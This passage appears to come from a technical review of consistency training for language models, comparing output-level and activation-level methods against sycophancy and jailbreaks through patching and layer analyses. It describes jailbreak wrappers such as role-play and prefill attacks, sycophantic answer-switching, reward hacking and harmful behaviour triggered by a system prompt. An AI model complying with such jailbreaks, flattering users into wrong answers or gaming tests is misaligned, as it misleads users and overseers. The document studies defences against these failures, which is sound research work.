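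In the two-number model, with a = (2, 0) as the clean state, the ACT loss at that layer is 18 before training, 0 under Merge, 9 under Keep and 36 under Stretch. The ACT loss therefore differs among three rules that all have a margin loss of zero.

The idea for ACT came from activation patching. Irpan and colleagues took Gemma 2 2B before ACT training and replaced the wrapped prompt's activations with those from the clean prompt at every layer and position. This raised the rate at which the model resisted a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%, which is why ACT covers all layers. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically, so they restricted the loss to the closing tokens that the two prompts share.

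Shah and colleagues used the same loss but computed the clean activations once and stored them, so each training step needs only one forward and backward pass, on the wrapped prompt. They also added a term that applies the loss to harmless prompts paired with themselves. Because the target comes from the starting model, this term penalises changes to the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

Gautam and colleagues moved the comparison to two other places in the network. MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) looks inside the MLP, which expands the incoming vector x into a longer one, z, before a last matrix compresses it again:

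$$z = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\big(\tilde z_{t,\ell},\, z_{t,\ell}\big)\right)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, L is the number of layers, and n is the number of matched tokens. The vector with the tilde comes from the wrapped prompt, and the other comes from the clean prompt under the starting weights. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a wrapped vector that points the same way as the clean one but is twice as long has zero loss here. ACT's squared distance would penalise the difference in length.

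Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares where the model looks. Each layer has several attention heads, and at each token a head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the tokens up to that point. AttCT takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped weights, averaged over layers, heads and tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \frac{1}{L\,H\,n}\sum_{\ell,h,t} \text{JSD}\left(A^{\text{clean}}_{t,\ell,h} \,\|\, A^{\text{wrapped}}_{t,\ell,h}\right)$$

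A is the set of attention weights for one head at one token, and H is the number of heads. Matching weights don't guarantee matching states, because a head can attend to the same positions in both prompts but bring in different information if the vectors at those positions differ.

Researchers had trained internal states on true paraphrases before these methods existed. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to bring the hidden states of paraphrased instructions closer together. To stop all the states from collapsing into one, the loss also pushed apart examples that had the same instruction but a different input and output. ACT uses a frozen target to prevent this collapse. Unlike ACT, this method, called contrastive training, needs labelled data.

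### The shared suffix

Comparing two prompts token by token requires deciding which tokens correspond. In the language models here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so any tokens before the first difference between two prompts have identical states. Comparing them gives zero loss and doesn't change the model. Gautam and colleagues had this problem with prefill attacks, where the attacker's words come after the whole prompt. The prompt's own states are the same with or without those words, so ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had almost nothing to train on.

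The useful comparison is therefore at tokens after the point where the prompts differ. ACT uses the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. When a sentence about a math expert comes before "What is 2 + 2?", the suffix includes the whole question and its options, but when a jailbreak adds text at the end, it includes only the tokens after that text. For MLPCT and AttCT, Gautam and colleagues matched the shared text by its character positions, so their comparison includes the question's tokens even if other text follows them.

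Neither approach helps much when the question itself is reworded. Shah and colleagues trained on requests and jailbreak rewrites that shared no closing words with them. The shared suffix was typically about six tokens long, made up of the fixed chat-template markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's, plus the first markers of the reasoning section. The rewrites also added misleading framing, so they weren't true paraphrases, but the same limit would apply to those.

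"Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both end with a question mark and whatever the chat template adds after it. ACT would compare the states at only those closing tokens, in every layer, so it would never compare "effusion" with "fluid". Training can still change the states at those words, because the closing tokens attend to them, but the loss doesn't reward making them alike. The model could satisfy the loss by using attention at the closing tokens to extract the same information from both questions, even if the states at their words remain different.

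This may be enough for a yes/no answer, which the model produces from the last of those positions, but it may not be for a longer one, because the model can attend to the unmatched words as it writes each new token. Irpan and colleagues suggest that this and plain factual errors are why patching the whole prompt still left 14% of cases uncorrected.

ACT's loss targets the closing tokens, so a small distance between activations there shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A small distance at the question's own words would be more informative about merging, because the loss didn't target them. After output-level training, a small distance at either place would be a side effect.

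### Which weights could change

Each study trained only some of its model's weights, which limits where a change can originate.

| Study | Losses | Prompt versions | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | BCT, ACT | Clean and wrapped | Attention weights only |
| Gautam and colleagues | BCT, ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | Clean and wrapped | LoRA on attention only |
| Hejabi and colleagues | Swarm distillation, Flip-Flop Consistency | Same content in different templates | LoRA on attention and MLPs in every layer |
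| Shah and colleagues | BCT, ACT | Clean requests and adversarial versions | LoRA |

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, the value matrix what information it takes from them, and the output matrix how it writes that information into the residual stream. Gautam and colleagues trained all four in some experiments and only the query and value matrices in others, so their runs differed in which parts of the head training could change.

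Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues trained the MLPs. An MLP with fixed weights still produces a different output when its input changes, so a changed MLP output in a late layer of these models comes from a changed attention output in that layer or an earlier one. The vectors that score each token of the vocabulary also stayed fixed, so a corrected answer had to come from a changed final state. If the correction happens late in these models, some late layer must write something different into the residual stream.

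A study that trains only a band of layers can't find a change in representation before the first trained layer, whichever loss it uses. In one run of ACT on Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues updated only the second half of the layers. The first half computed exactly what it had before, so any new similarity between the model's representations of the prompts had to begin after the midpoint.

Which weights are trained may matter more for paraphrases than for wrapped prompts. Training attention alone could teach a model to ignore a misleading cue, but treating two different terms as the same might also require changes to the MLPs. None of these studies tested this. Hejabi and colleagues trained the MLPs on reworded prompts, while the two studies of attention weights used wrapped ones, so a difference in what they found inside their models could come from the weights, the prompts or the loss.

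## Does training on outputs alone pull the activations together?

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first direct test of whether training on outputs alone pulls activations together. They tracked the activation distance between clean and wrapped prompts while training Gemma 3 4B with BCT. The model got better at resisting misleading suggestions, but the distance rose. This is evidence against the effect, but it comes from one small model and one kind of cue, and the distance could have risen for other reasons.

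### The training and its effect on answers

The study covered five models: the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained each one against sycophancy and, separately, against jailbreaks.

For sycophancy, the clean prompts were science and reasoning questions from three public datasets. Each wrapped prompt added a user's preference for a wrong option, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The test added wrong suggestions to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. For jailbreaks, the clean prompts were plainly harmful requests, and the wrapped versions hid them in, for example, a role-play or a long list of harmless requests. One of the two jailbreak tests had 1,068 prompts built from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously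 harmful requests.

Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best balanced resistance and usefulness, so the table compares the best BCT run with the best ACT run. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer: untrained | BCT | ACT | ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeed: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
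| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

On sycophancy, BCT and ACT scored within 2.5 points of each other on every model, although only BCT clearly improved Gemini. Neither method changed accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions by more than 2.5 points. The source of the saved answers mattered much more, since training Gemini on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

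They also tried direct preference optimisation, another output-level method, which trains a model to prefer its clean-prompt answer over its wrapped-prompt answer. It scored highest on Gemma 2 2B, at 72.0%, but made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering its score from 86.0% to 73.0%.

BCT protected against jailbreaks much better than ACT. It cut the ClearHarm success rate on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But ACT led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. On 105 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, Gemini answered 98% before training, 95% after ACT and 73% after BCT. Part of BCT's drop in helpfulness came from the rule for choosing the best run, since other BCT settings lost less helpfulness but improved safety less. A prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. On deliberately difficult cases, it agreed with the researchers 91% of the time about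 unsafe answers and 79% about needless refusals.

ACT, which trains the model to merge its states at the closing tokens, stopped fewer jailbreaks than BCT. This is only weak evidence that BCT doesn't work by merging those states, because ACT has few tokens to match when jailbreak text follows the request, and the model can still attend to that text as it writes.

One example fits this explanation. A jailbreak told Gemini to play a boastful genius who never declines a question. After BCT, the model refused flatly. After ACT, it also withheld the requested instructions, but stayed in character. The jailbreak wrapper still affected the ACT-trained model's answer, even though training had pulled the activations at the end of the prompt towards those for the clean prompt.

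### What the two curves show

In their sycophancy runs on Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues plotted the loss for BCT, which matches outputs, while training with ACT, which matches activations, and vice versa. The activation distance rose during BCT, and BCT's cross-entropy loss barely fell during ACT. This suggests that the two methods led to different solutions, since otherwise each should have lowered the other's loss. Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model in 2026 with four losses, and BCT again mostly lowered only its own.

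When the user's preference comes before the question, as in the example above, the distance covers the whole question and its options, which is far more text than it could cover with paraphrases.

The rise during BCT means that matching answers don't guarantee matching states. Similarly, the Stretch rule in the two-number model reduced the loss on the answers to zero while moving the states apart.

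ACT's failure to lower BCT's loss is harder to interpret. The ACT-trained model resisted suggestions 73.3% of the time, about as often as the BCT-trained model, so its answers must have changed a good deal. But BCT's loss is the cross-entropy averaged over every token of the saved answer. If a saved answer is 100 tokens long and ACT raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 90%, the loss on that one token falls by 1.5, but the average falls by only 0.015. If the saved answers included much explanation, the loss could stay nearly flat even though the model's choices changed a lot.

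In a post about the paper, Irpan and colleagues say that BCT and ACT find "mechanistically different solutions". The curves show that the two kinds of training change the model differently, but each curve reduces thousands of numbers to one, and neither shows which layers changed.

### Clues about depth

The patching experiment that led to ACT gives some information about depth, but only for the untrained Gemma 2 2B. Patching layer 20 alone raised resistance from 49% to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%.

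The 86% is about as high as the score could go. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of MMLU questions right when nobody suggests an answer. If its mistakes fall evenly across the three wrong options, it picks any particular wrong option 13% of the time. So if it ignored suggestions completely, it would avoid the suggested wrong answer about 87% of the time.

Patching layer 20 of the model's 26 closed less than half of the gap, so making the closing states alike at one late layer is not enough to remove the suggestion's influence. A likely reason is that attention in the last few layers can bring the suggestion back in from its own words, which have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The paper describes patching every position and the post describes patching only the shared closing tokens, but the suggestion's words stay unpatched either way.

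ACT training on the same model reached 64%, about the same as patching one layer, although its loss covered every layer. Either the trained states still differed noticeably from the clean ones, or they matched less closely on MMLU than on the training questions.

The ACT run that updated only the second half of this model's layers did slightly worse than the full version. F1, here the harmonic mean of resistance to suggestions and MMLU accuracy, fell from 0.612 to 0.600. Resistance fell from 64.0% to 60.0%, while accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.0%, which is small enough to be noise. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms behind sycophancy aren't confined to the later layers.

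That seems right, but training only the second half of the model still gave about three quarters of the full improvement over the untrained model, which resisted 48.9% of suggestions. Since the first half couldn't change, most of ACT's benefit didn't require the prompts to become more alike in the first 13 layers. The ablation covered only ACT, so it can't show which layers BCT relies on.

The researchers also trained Gemini against jailbreaks with both losses at once. Averaged over the two jailbreak tests, 6.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7% after BCT alone and 38.1% after ACT alone. The model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as the 75.5% after BCT alone.

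This result doesn't establish that merging the activations adds nothing once the outputs match. The combined run multiplied ACT's loss by 0.0001, the weight that worked best for ACT alone, and Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients dominated ACT's. The comparison also covers only behaviour. The activations may not have moved any closer than they did under BCT, in which case the experiment didn't test the effect of merging or of depth.

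### Could a rising distance hide merging?

The simplest reading of the curves is that BCT doesn't pull the prompts' activations together. That reading could be wrong in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

The plotted distance is ACT's loss, which compares the trained model's state on the wrapped prompt with the original model's state on the clean prompt. Merging concerns the distance between the two prompts' states inside the same trained model. In the two-number model, the clean state started at (2, 0) and the wrapped state at (−1, 3), a squared distance of 18. If training moved both to (2, 5), the states would have merged completely, but the plotted curve would rise because the wrapped state would be a squared distance of 25 from the original clean state.

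The clean prompt's states almost certainly drift somewhat, because the same attention weights process both prompts and BCT's loss has no term that holds the clean states in place. But if the two prompts had ended up with the same states, the clean prompt's states would have to have drifted further than the suggestion originally pushed them, because the distance grew during training. That would be surprising, since accuracy on unmodified questions barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.0%, though accuracy is only a rough guide to how far the states moved.

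The average over layers is a more serious problem. ACT's loss squares the distances, so layers with long vectors count for more, and vectors usually get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured the average length in a 46-layer Gemma model at about 940 in the first layer and 42,900 in the last. If two prompts differed by 10% of the average length in each of these layers, the last layer would contribute about 2,000 times as much to the loss as the first. Complete agreement in the early layers would hardly change the total, and a small increase in distance in the last layers could outweigh a large decrease in the middle ones.

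The effect may be much milder in small models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that vector length grew by a factor of only 1.5 across the layers it analysed in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 4.4 in Qwen3-8B. If Gemma 3 4B is like Gemma 2 2B, the average weights its layers fairly evenly, and the rise is harder to attribute to the last few layers alone. If it is like the 46-layer model, the rise may come almost entirely from those last layers. States that came together in the middle layers and separated again near the output wouldn't count as merged, but the model would still have processed the two prompts alike through much of the network.

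Differences in vector length can also make straight-line distance misleading within a single layer. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so what it computes depends much more on a vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. If BCT doubled the length of the wrapped prompt's vectors without turning them, the straight-line distance would grow by a whole vector length, but the next layer would compute almost the same thing. The extra length would still have some effect later, because whatever the next layer adds would be smaller in proportion to the vector. Measuring the angle between the vectors as well would distinguish changes in length from changes in direction.

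The strongest objection is that only a few directions may matter for the answer. Each state in Gemma 3 4B is a list of 2,560 numbers. Suppose the suggestion shifts the state by 10 units along one direction, and this shift causes the wrong answer. BCT removes the shift, which lowers the squared distance by 100. Suppose training also adds an unrelated difference of 0.22 in each of the other 2,559 directions. Together these add about 124 to the squared distance, so the total rises even though training has removed the only difference that affected the answer.

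When BCT corrects an answer, it must make the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts more alike in one respect by the end of the network. The wrapped prompt's final state has to move towards the clean prompt's along the direction that separates the suggested option from the right one. This would happen under both late correction and merging. The two hypotheses differ in how early the change appears and how many other differences between the prompts disappear with it, and a single average over layers and directions can't show either.

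BCT also left much of the sycophancy in place. By the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B, a Gemma 3 4B that ignored suggestions completely would avoid the suggested answer about 89% of the time. BCT raised the rate from 62% to 74%, a little under half of the possible improvement. A model that still follows suggestions this often must carry the suggestion into its final state on many questions, so complete merging was unlikely in this run. More thorough training of the same kind might affect the activations differently.

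Training is also less likely to merge the activations for clean and wrapped prompts than those for paraphrases. BCT penalises the model for following the suggestion in a wrapped prompt but not for representing it, and information about the suggestion may be useful later, while information about exact wording rarely is. An increase in the distance between clean and wrapped prompts is therefore weak evidence that the distance between paraphrases would also increase.

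## Do patching experiments show a late correction in output-trained models?

Patching activations from a trained model into the untrained one can help show at what depth output-level training changes a model, which a distance averaged over all layers can't. In 2026, Gautam and colleagues ran such tests on Gemma 3 4B, for which Irpan and colleagues had plotted distance curves. Gautam's team trained one copy with BCT and one each with the activation-level methods ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, then compared each copy with the original.

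They conclude that BCT, like the other methods, acts through the residual stream but changes it in a different direction, and that its effect isn't confined to layers near the output. This would be evidence against late correction. But their BCT-trained model followed users' wrong suggestions as often as the original model did, so we can learn little from the tests about a model that output-level training has made consistent.

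### BCT hardly changed the model's answers

These experiments used only clean and wrapped prompts, not paraphrases. The wrapped prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU in which a user suggests a wrong option. Gautam and colleagues measured a bias rate, which is how much more often the model picks that option when the user suggests it than when nobody does. A rate of 0.520 means the model picks it 52 percentage points more often.

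They trained each copy for one pass over 4,000 prompts, using rank-8 LoRA. The table gives the bias rates on MMLU, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.451 | 0.413 | −0.008 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 | 0.242 | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.072 |
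| Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

The activation-level methods removed nearly all of the bias, but BCT had little effect on Gemma 3 4B, lowering its bias rate only from 0.436 to 0.418 on held-out questions of the kind used in training. BCT's only sizeable reduction on MMLU was in Qwen3 4B, where the rate fell by about a third, but the internal analysis covers only Gemma 3 4B.

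BCT worked much better on other failures in the same paper. Prefill attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points in Gemma 3 27B, and BCT cut both increases to zero. When a user rejected every answer for 20 turns, 62.4% of Gemma 3 27B's last replies to everyday requests showed high distress. After BCT none did, while the three activation-level methods raised the share to between 84.8% and 89.6%. When the prompt listed 32 harmless-looking facts about a villain or dictator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on that identity 93% of the time before BCT and never afterwards.

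The fourth failure involved models that had learned harmful behaviour tied to one system prompt. Restoring that prompt brought back misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time in three models, and BCT reduced this to nearly zero. When Gautam and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, at most 4% of the BCT-trained models' answers were misaligned. These models would have been better for studying how output-level training works, because BCT had changed their answers.

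### Four losses, tracked together

Gautam and colleagues computed all four losses on the same data at every training step and repeated the runs with a second random seed. Training on any one of the three activation-level losses lowered the other two. BCT mostly lowered its own loss, and the activation-level methods lowered BCT's loss by less than they lowered one another's. The four losses have different scales, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

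Some of the overlap among the activation-level methods follows from how a transformer works. If two prompts have the same residual stream at the tokens a layer reads, that layer computes the same attention weights and the same MLP states for both. Lowering ACT's loss should therefore also lower the losses of the other two methods.

The BCT loss fell even though the bias rate didn't. The loss can fall because the model gets better at reproducing the format or wording of its clean-prompt answers, without choosing a different option. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has become consistent, and the model's internal changes may have had little to do with consistency.

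### The direction in which training moved the state

Gautam and colleagues then ran 300 MMLU prompts through the original model and each trained copy, and recorded activations at the last token before the answer. For each method m they computed a base-to-trained shift:

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\text{base})}(x)\right]$$

Here h is the activation at a given point in the network, and both models receive the same prompt x. They calculated the shift separately for the residual stream, what attention adds to it, and what the MLP adds to it. They then compared methods by the cosine between their shifts, which is negative when two shifts point in opposing directions.

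At layer 13, the shifts of the three activation-level methods had an average cosine similarity with one another of about 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the MLP output. Their cosines with BCT's shift were near zero at the same layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 for the MLP output at layer 28.

One of the study's controls was a copy fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no consistency loss. Its shift was much less similar to the activation-level methods' shifts than those were to one another. The other control was a random direction scaled to the average length of the real shifts, and its cosines with them were near zero. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.75 and −0.22 are both far from chance.

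The agreement among the three activation-level methods could arise without any special mechanism, because they all train towards the original model's internal states on the clean prompt. If ACT worked perfectly, its shift on a wrapped prompt would equal the original model's state on the clean prompt minus its state on the wrapped prompt. MLPCT and AttCT target other parts of the same computation and should push in roughly the same direction.

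If the activation-level shifts point roughly from the wrapped state towards the clean one, BCT's cosines imply that it didn't move the state that way at layer 13, and that the MLP's contribution at layer 28 moved partly away from the clean state. That would fit the rise in activation distance that Irpan and colleagues saw during BCT. This is an inference, because Gautam and colleagues didn't compare BCT's shift with the clean-minus-wrapped difference.

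A cosine near zero doesn't show whether training corrected the answer. In the two-number model, the second wording starts at (−1, 3). Merge moves it to (2, 0), a shift of (3, −3), and Stretch moves it to (2, 6), a shift of (3, 3). The cosine between these shifts is zero, yet both rules correct the wrong answer. A shift that didn't improve the answer could have the same cosine, and the bias rate of 0.524 suggests that BCT's shift didn't improve it.

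The choice of prompts also favoured the activation-level methods. The cosines at layer 13 are averages over prompts that the original model got wrong and at least one consistency-trained copy got right. Since BCT hardly changed the bias rate, an activation-level method had probably succeeded on most of these prompts.

Gautam and colleagues also used a linear fit to test whether the change in a layer's attention output predicts the change in its MLP output. The fit was strong for the activation-level methods and for BCT, though noisier for BCT. For ordinary instruction training, it explained only 20% of the variation. The fit was worse between layers that were farther apart. This shows that neighbouring parts of the network changed together, which could happen whether or not the clean and wrapped states became more alike.

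### The blocking test

The claim that BCT isn't confined to late layers rests mainly on a test in the paper's appendix, which used 32 prompts and had three steps:

1. Run the original model and record the margin between the correct and the suggested answer.
2. Run it again, adding one method's shift at an attention or MLP output. Record the new margin and how much the residual stream changes at each later layer.
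3. Run it a third time with the same addition, but subtract the recorded change from the residual stream at one later layer.

If the shift raises the margin by 3 and the subtraction leaves it only 0.1 above its starting value, the subtraction blocks 97% of the effect. For all four methods, blocking at any tested layer between 14 and 32 removed essentially all of the effect. Gautam and colleagues infer that the residual stream carries the effect in every case, and that BCT is "not output-proximal in the layer sense".

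A standard transformer almost guarantees this result, because its layers communicate mainly through the residual stream, a point that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also makes. An addition at the last token can't affect earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Subtracting the recorded change at a later layer therefore restores exactly the state the original model would have had there. Every layer after that produces its usual output, so even a random vector would give a blocked share of 100%.

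In some newer models, information can reach later layers outside the residual stream. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention keys and values computed in earlier layers (*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, 2026). A change subtracted from the stream could therefore still reach later layers, and the blocking test could fail in that model. Gemma 3 4B does not reuse keys and values this way.

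The test also can't show the depth at which BCT acts, because the researchers chose where to add the shift. BCT's shift at layer 13 does show that training had altered the states by then, but any LoRA training that covers the early layers would do this. An altered state in an early layer needn't be the cause of a corrected answer, and there was hardly any correction here.

Two related tests are more informative. In the first, Gautam and colleagues added each method's shift at one point in the network and compared the resulting changes further on. Adding the shift from ACT, MLPCT or AttCT reproduced much of the change that the other two methods make, and far more of it than a random direction did. BCT's shift resembled theirs much less. In the second, they added each shift at the MLP output of layer 28 and compared the effects on each prompt's margin. The activation-level methods had similar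 effects, while BCT's effects tended to go in the opposite direction.

At several places, BCT's shift and the average activation-level shift also moved the margin in opposite directions. The activation-level methods taught the model to resist suggestions, so adding BCT's shift at those places probably pushed the model towards the suggested answer. This is further evidence that BCT had learned something other than resisting suggestions on these prompts, and a poor guide to what a successful BCT run would do.

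### Copying one activation at layer 26

Gautam and colleagues replaced the original model's activation at the last prompt token with a trained copy's activation on the same prompt, and repeated this at many layers. A single residual-stream activation from the ACT copy at layer 26 recovered 78% of that copy's accuracy gain. Patches from the activation-level copies worked best between layers 22 and 32. Patches at early layers and patches from the BCT copy made little difference.

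The appendix's phrase "mid-to-late" describes this activation more accurately than "mid-layer", the term in the paper's main text. Gautam and colleagues also write of a "shared mid-layer representational correction" in a workshop abstract. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so layer 26 is about three quarters of the way through, and the best range runs from roughly 65% to 94% of the depth.

The range of layers matters because the answer may already be complete by then. In Rana's ordinary models, the last token's state began to identify the answer before three quarters of the depth. Copying that state from a later layer would carry the finished answer into the original model, however and wherever training had corrected it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that a patched activation reflects everything the donor model did in earlier layers. So the patch shows that the correction had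 reached the last token by layer 26, but an early change, a late change or a mixture could have produced the correction.

The failure of the early patches doesn't settle this either. ACT trains on all the closing text that the two prompts share, which can include the whole question. If training changed the states of the question's words in layer 5, the change might not reach the last token until layer 22, and copying the last token's state at layer 5 would miss it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a similar problem, in which a behaviour needs two components at once, so restoring either one alone has no effect.

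The 78% is also a share of only those prompts on which the original model gave the suggested answer and the activation-level copy gave the correct one. The original model therefore scores 0% on this set and the copy 100%, so the figure isn't an overall gain in accuracy. It also doesn't measure how many correct answers the patch would spoil on other prompts.

The selection matters even more for the BCT copy, which presumably still gave the suggested answer on many of these prompts, since its bias rate hadn't fallen. Copying a state that leads to a wrong answer will usually produce a wrong answer, whichever layer it comes from. The weak effect of the BCT patches is what one would expect from a model that training hadn't corrected, and it doesn't show where a working BCT model makes its correction.

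Accuracy is a coarse measure for a search over layers, because it changes only when the margin crosses zero. A patch that moves a margin from −0.2 to 0.1 counts as a full recovery, while one that moves it from −6 to −0.5 counts as no recovery. Early patches may therefore have had partial effects that the 78% figure and the figures around it don't capture.

How the prompt is disrupted can affect patching results as much as the choice of measure. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When they disrupted the prompt with random noise, patching the MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

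*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* used a stricter patching procedure to study a different question. It used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch and 512 others to test them. It compared each patch with a random change of the same size and with replacing an activation by itself, and it required an effect when copying in both directions. The description of the layer-26 patch mentions no separate questions for choosing the layer. It covers only copying from the trained model to the untrained one, so it can't show whether the fix depends on that activation.

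Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence about depth, though again only for activation-level training. Gautam and colleagues applied the AttCT loss to only the last quarter of Gemma 3 4B's layers, and the bias rate on MMLU fell from 0.517 to below 0.001. Doing the same with MLPCT lowered it from 0.532 to 0.108, compared with 0.070 when the loss covered every layer. Matching the prompts' attention patterns in the late layers was therefore enough to remove the suggestion's influence. But training could still update the LoRA matrices in earlier layers, so this doesn't show that the change happened in the late layers.

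### Clean and wrapped prompts inside the same model

The shift, the blocking test and the patch all compare the original model with a trained copy on the same prompt. They don't measure merging, which is when one trained model represents two prompts alike. Training can change a model's state on wrapped prompts a lot without bringing it any closer to its state on clean ones.

Gautam and colleagues compared clean and wrapped prompts, but only for jailbreaks and in models that had not been output-trained. They started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that each model refused when asked plainly. They then measured how much adding several kinds of jailbreak text changed the inputs to attention in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The changes were large, but nearly the same size whether the model went on to comply or refuse. How strongly the request's words attended to the jailbreak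 text didn't separate the two outcomes either.

This supports the worry that the overall distance between two prompts is a poor guide to whether their answers will match, since a few components may decide the outcome. When Gautam and colleagues completely switched off selected attention heads, compliance with held-out jailbreaks fell and behaviour on harmless requests changed little. Strengthening or weakening the same heads had weak and inconsistent effects.

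They also sampled 100 replies to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models and trained probes on the activations to predict whether the reply would comply. The probes did well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The signal was strongest in late layers for Llama but in early to middle layers for Gemma, so the depth at which probes can best predict a behaviour may differ between model families. But the activations came from the first ten generated tokens, so some of the probes may have detected only the opening words of a refusal.

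### Why BCT worked in 2025 but not here

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B. If we subtract the roughly 11% of cases in which the model would have picked the suggested option anyway, their scores give bias rates of about 0.27 before training and 0.15 after either BCT or ACT.

Gautam and colleagues started from 0.520, almost twice as high, and their ACT run removed almost all of the bias instead of halving it. The two studies must therefore have differed in more than how they ran BCT. They may well have worded the suggestions differently or used different answer formats, both of which can change how often a small model follows a user.

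The training also differed. Irpan and colleagues reported the best of several runs that trained the attention weights directly, while Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices. Gautam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003 when they tested different settings for MLPCT and AttCT. In their persona experiments, where BCT succeeded completely, the rate peaked at 0.0002, about 67 times as high. They don't state the rate for the BCT run on suggested answers. If it was the lower one, that run may have stopped long before BCT could take effect.

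Activation-level methods may work better in such a short, gentle run. ACT's loss gives every layer a target at every matched token, while BCT's loss depends only on the tokens of the saved answer, most of which the model may already predict well. A result from Gemma 3 27B also suggests that the recipe was weak. BCT training on suggested answers left about two thirds of the bias on held-out questions, while BCT training on jailbreak data, which contained no suggested answers, left only 42%.

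LoRA alone doesn't explain the failure. Africa and Mani also used it, and in models they had trained to reward hack (game a test instead of doing the task), BCT cut the rate of reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points. In models they had trained to be sycophantic, BCT raised the rate of sycophancy by 10.0 points on average and ACT raised it by 18.8. They attribute the increases to models that were already sycophantic on clean prompts, where consistency training reinforced the behaviour.

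That explanation doesn't fit Gemma 3 4B. ACT used the same model's clean-prompt states as its target and removed the bias, so the model's behaviour on clean prompts must have been good enough to copy. A weak BCT run is a more likely explanation.

Gautam and colleagues call the effects on the margin suggestive, and say that they haven't established a complete causal mechanism or shown that the pattern holds for other failures and model families. In a post about the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say that BCT "seems to find a different fix". But judging by the bias rate, BCT hadn't yet found a fix for suggested answers on Gemma 3 4B.

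## Which layers respond when the training pairs are real paraphrases?

The best evidence on true paraphrases comes from the MedGemma-4B study that supplied the two pleural questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model to answer paraphrase pairs alike, limiting the training to one band of its 34 layers at a time. Training any of the bands they tried made the answers more alike. Training the early layers worked best and training the last nine worked worst, but even that removed most of the difference. After training, they measured only the answers, so the study shows which layers can fix the disagreement but not whether the internal states merged.

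### A feature at layer 17

Before training, they looked for a difference between wordings inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few fixed directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. The autoencoder for layer 17 had 16,384 features, and about 70 were active at a time on medical text. Google had trained it on a general-purpose Gemma model, but it still captured 99.7% of the variance in MedGemma's activations.

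One feature, number 3818, changed a lot between the wordings of some questions. To test whether the change mattered, they subtracted it from the paraphrase's state at layer 17:

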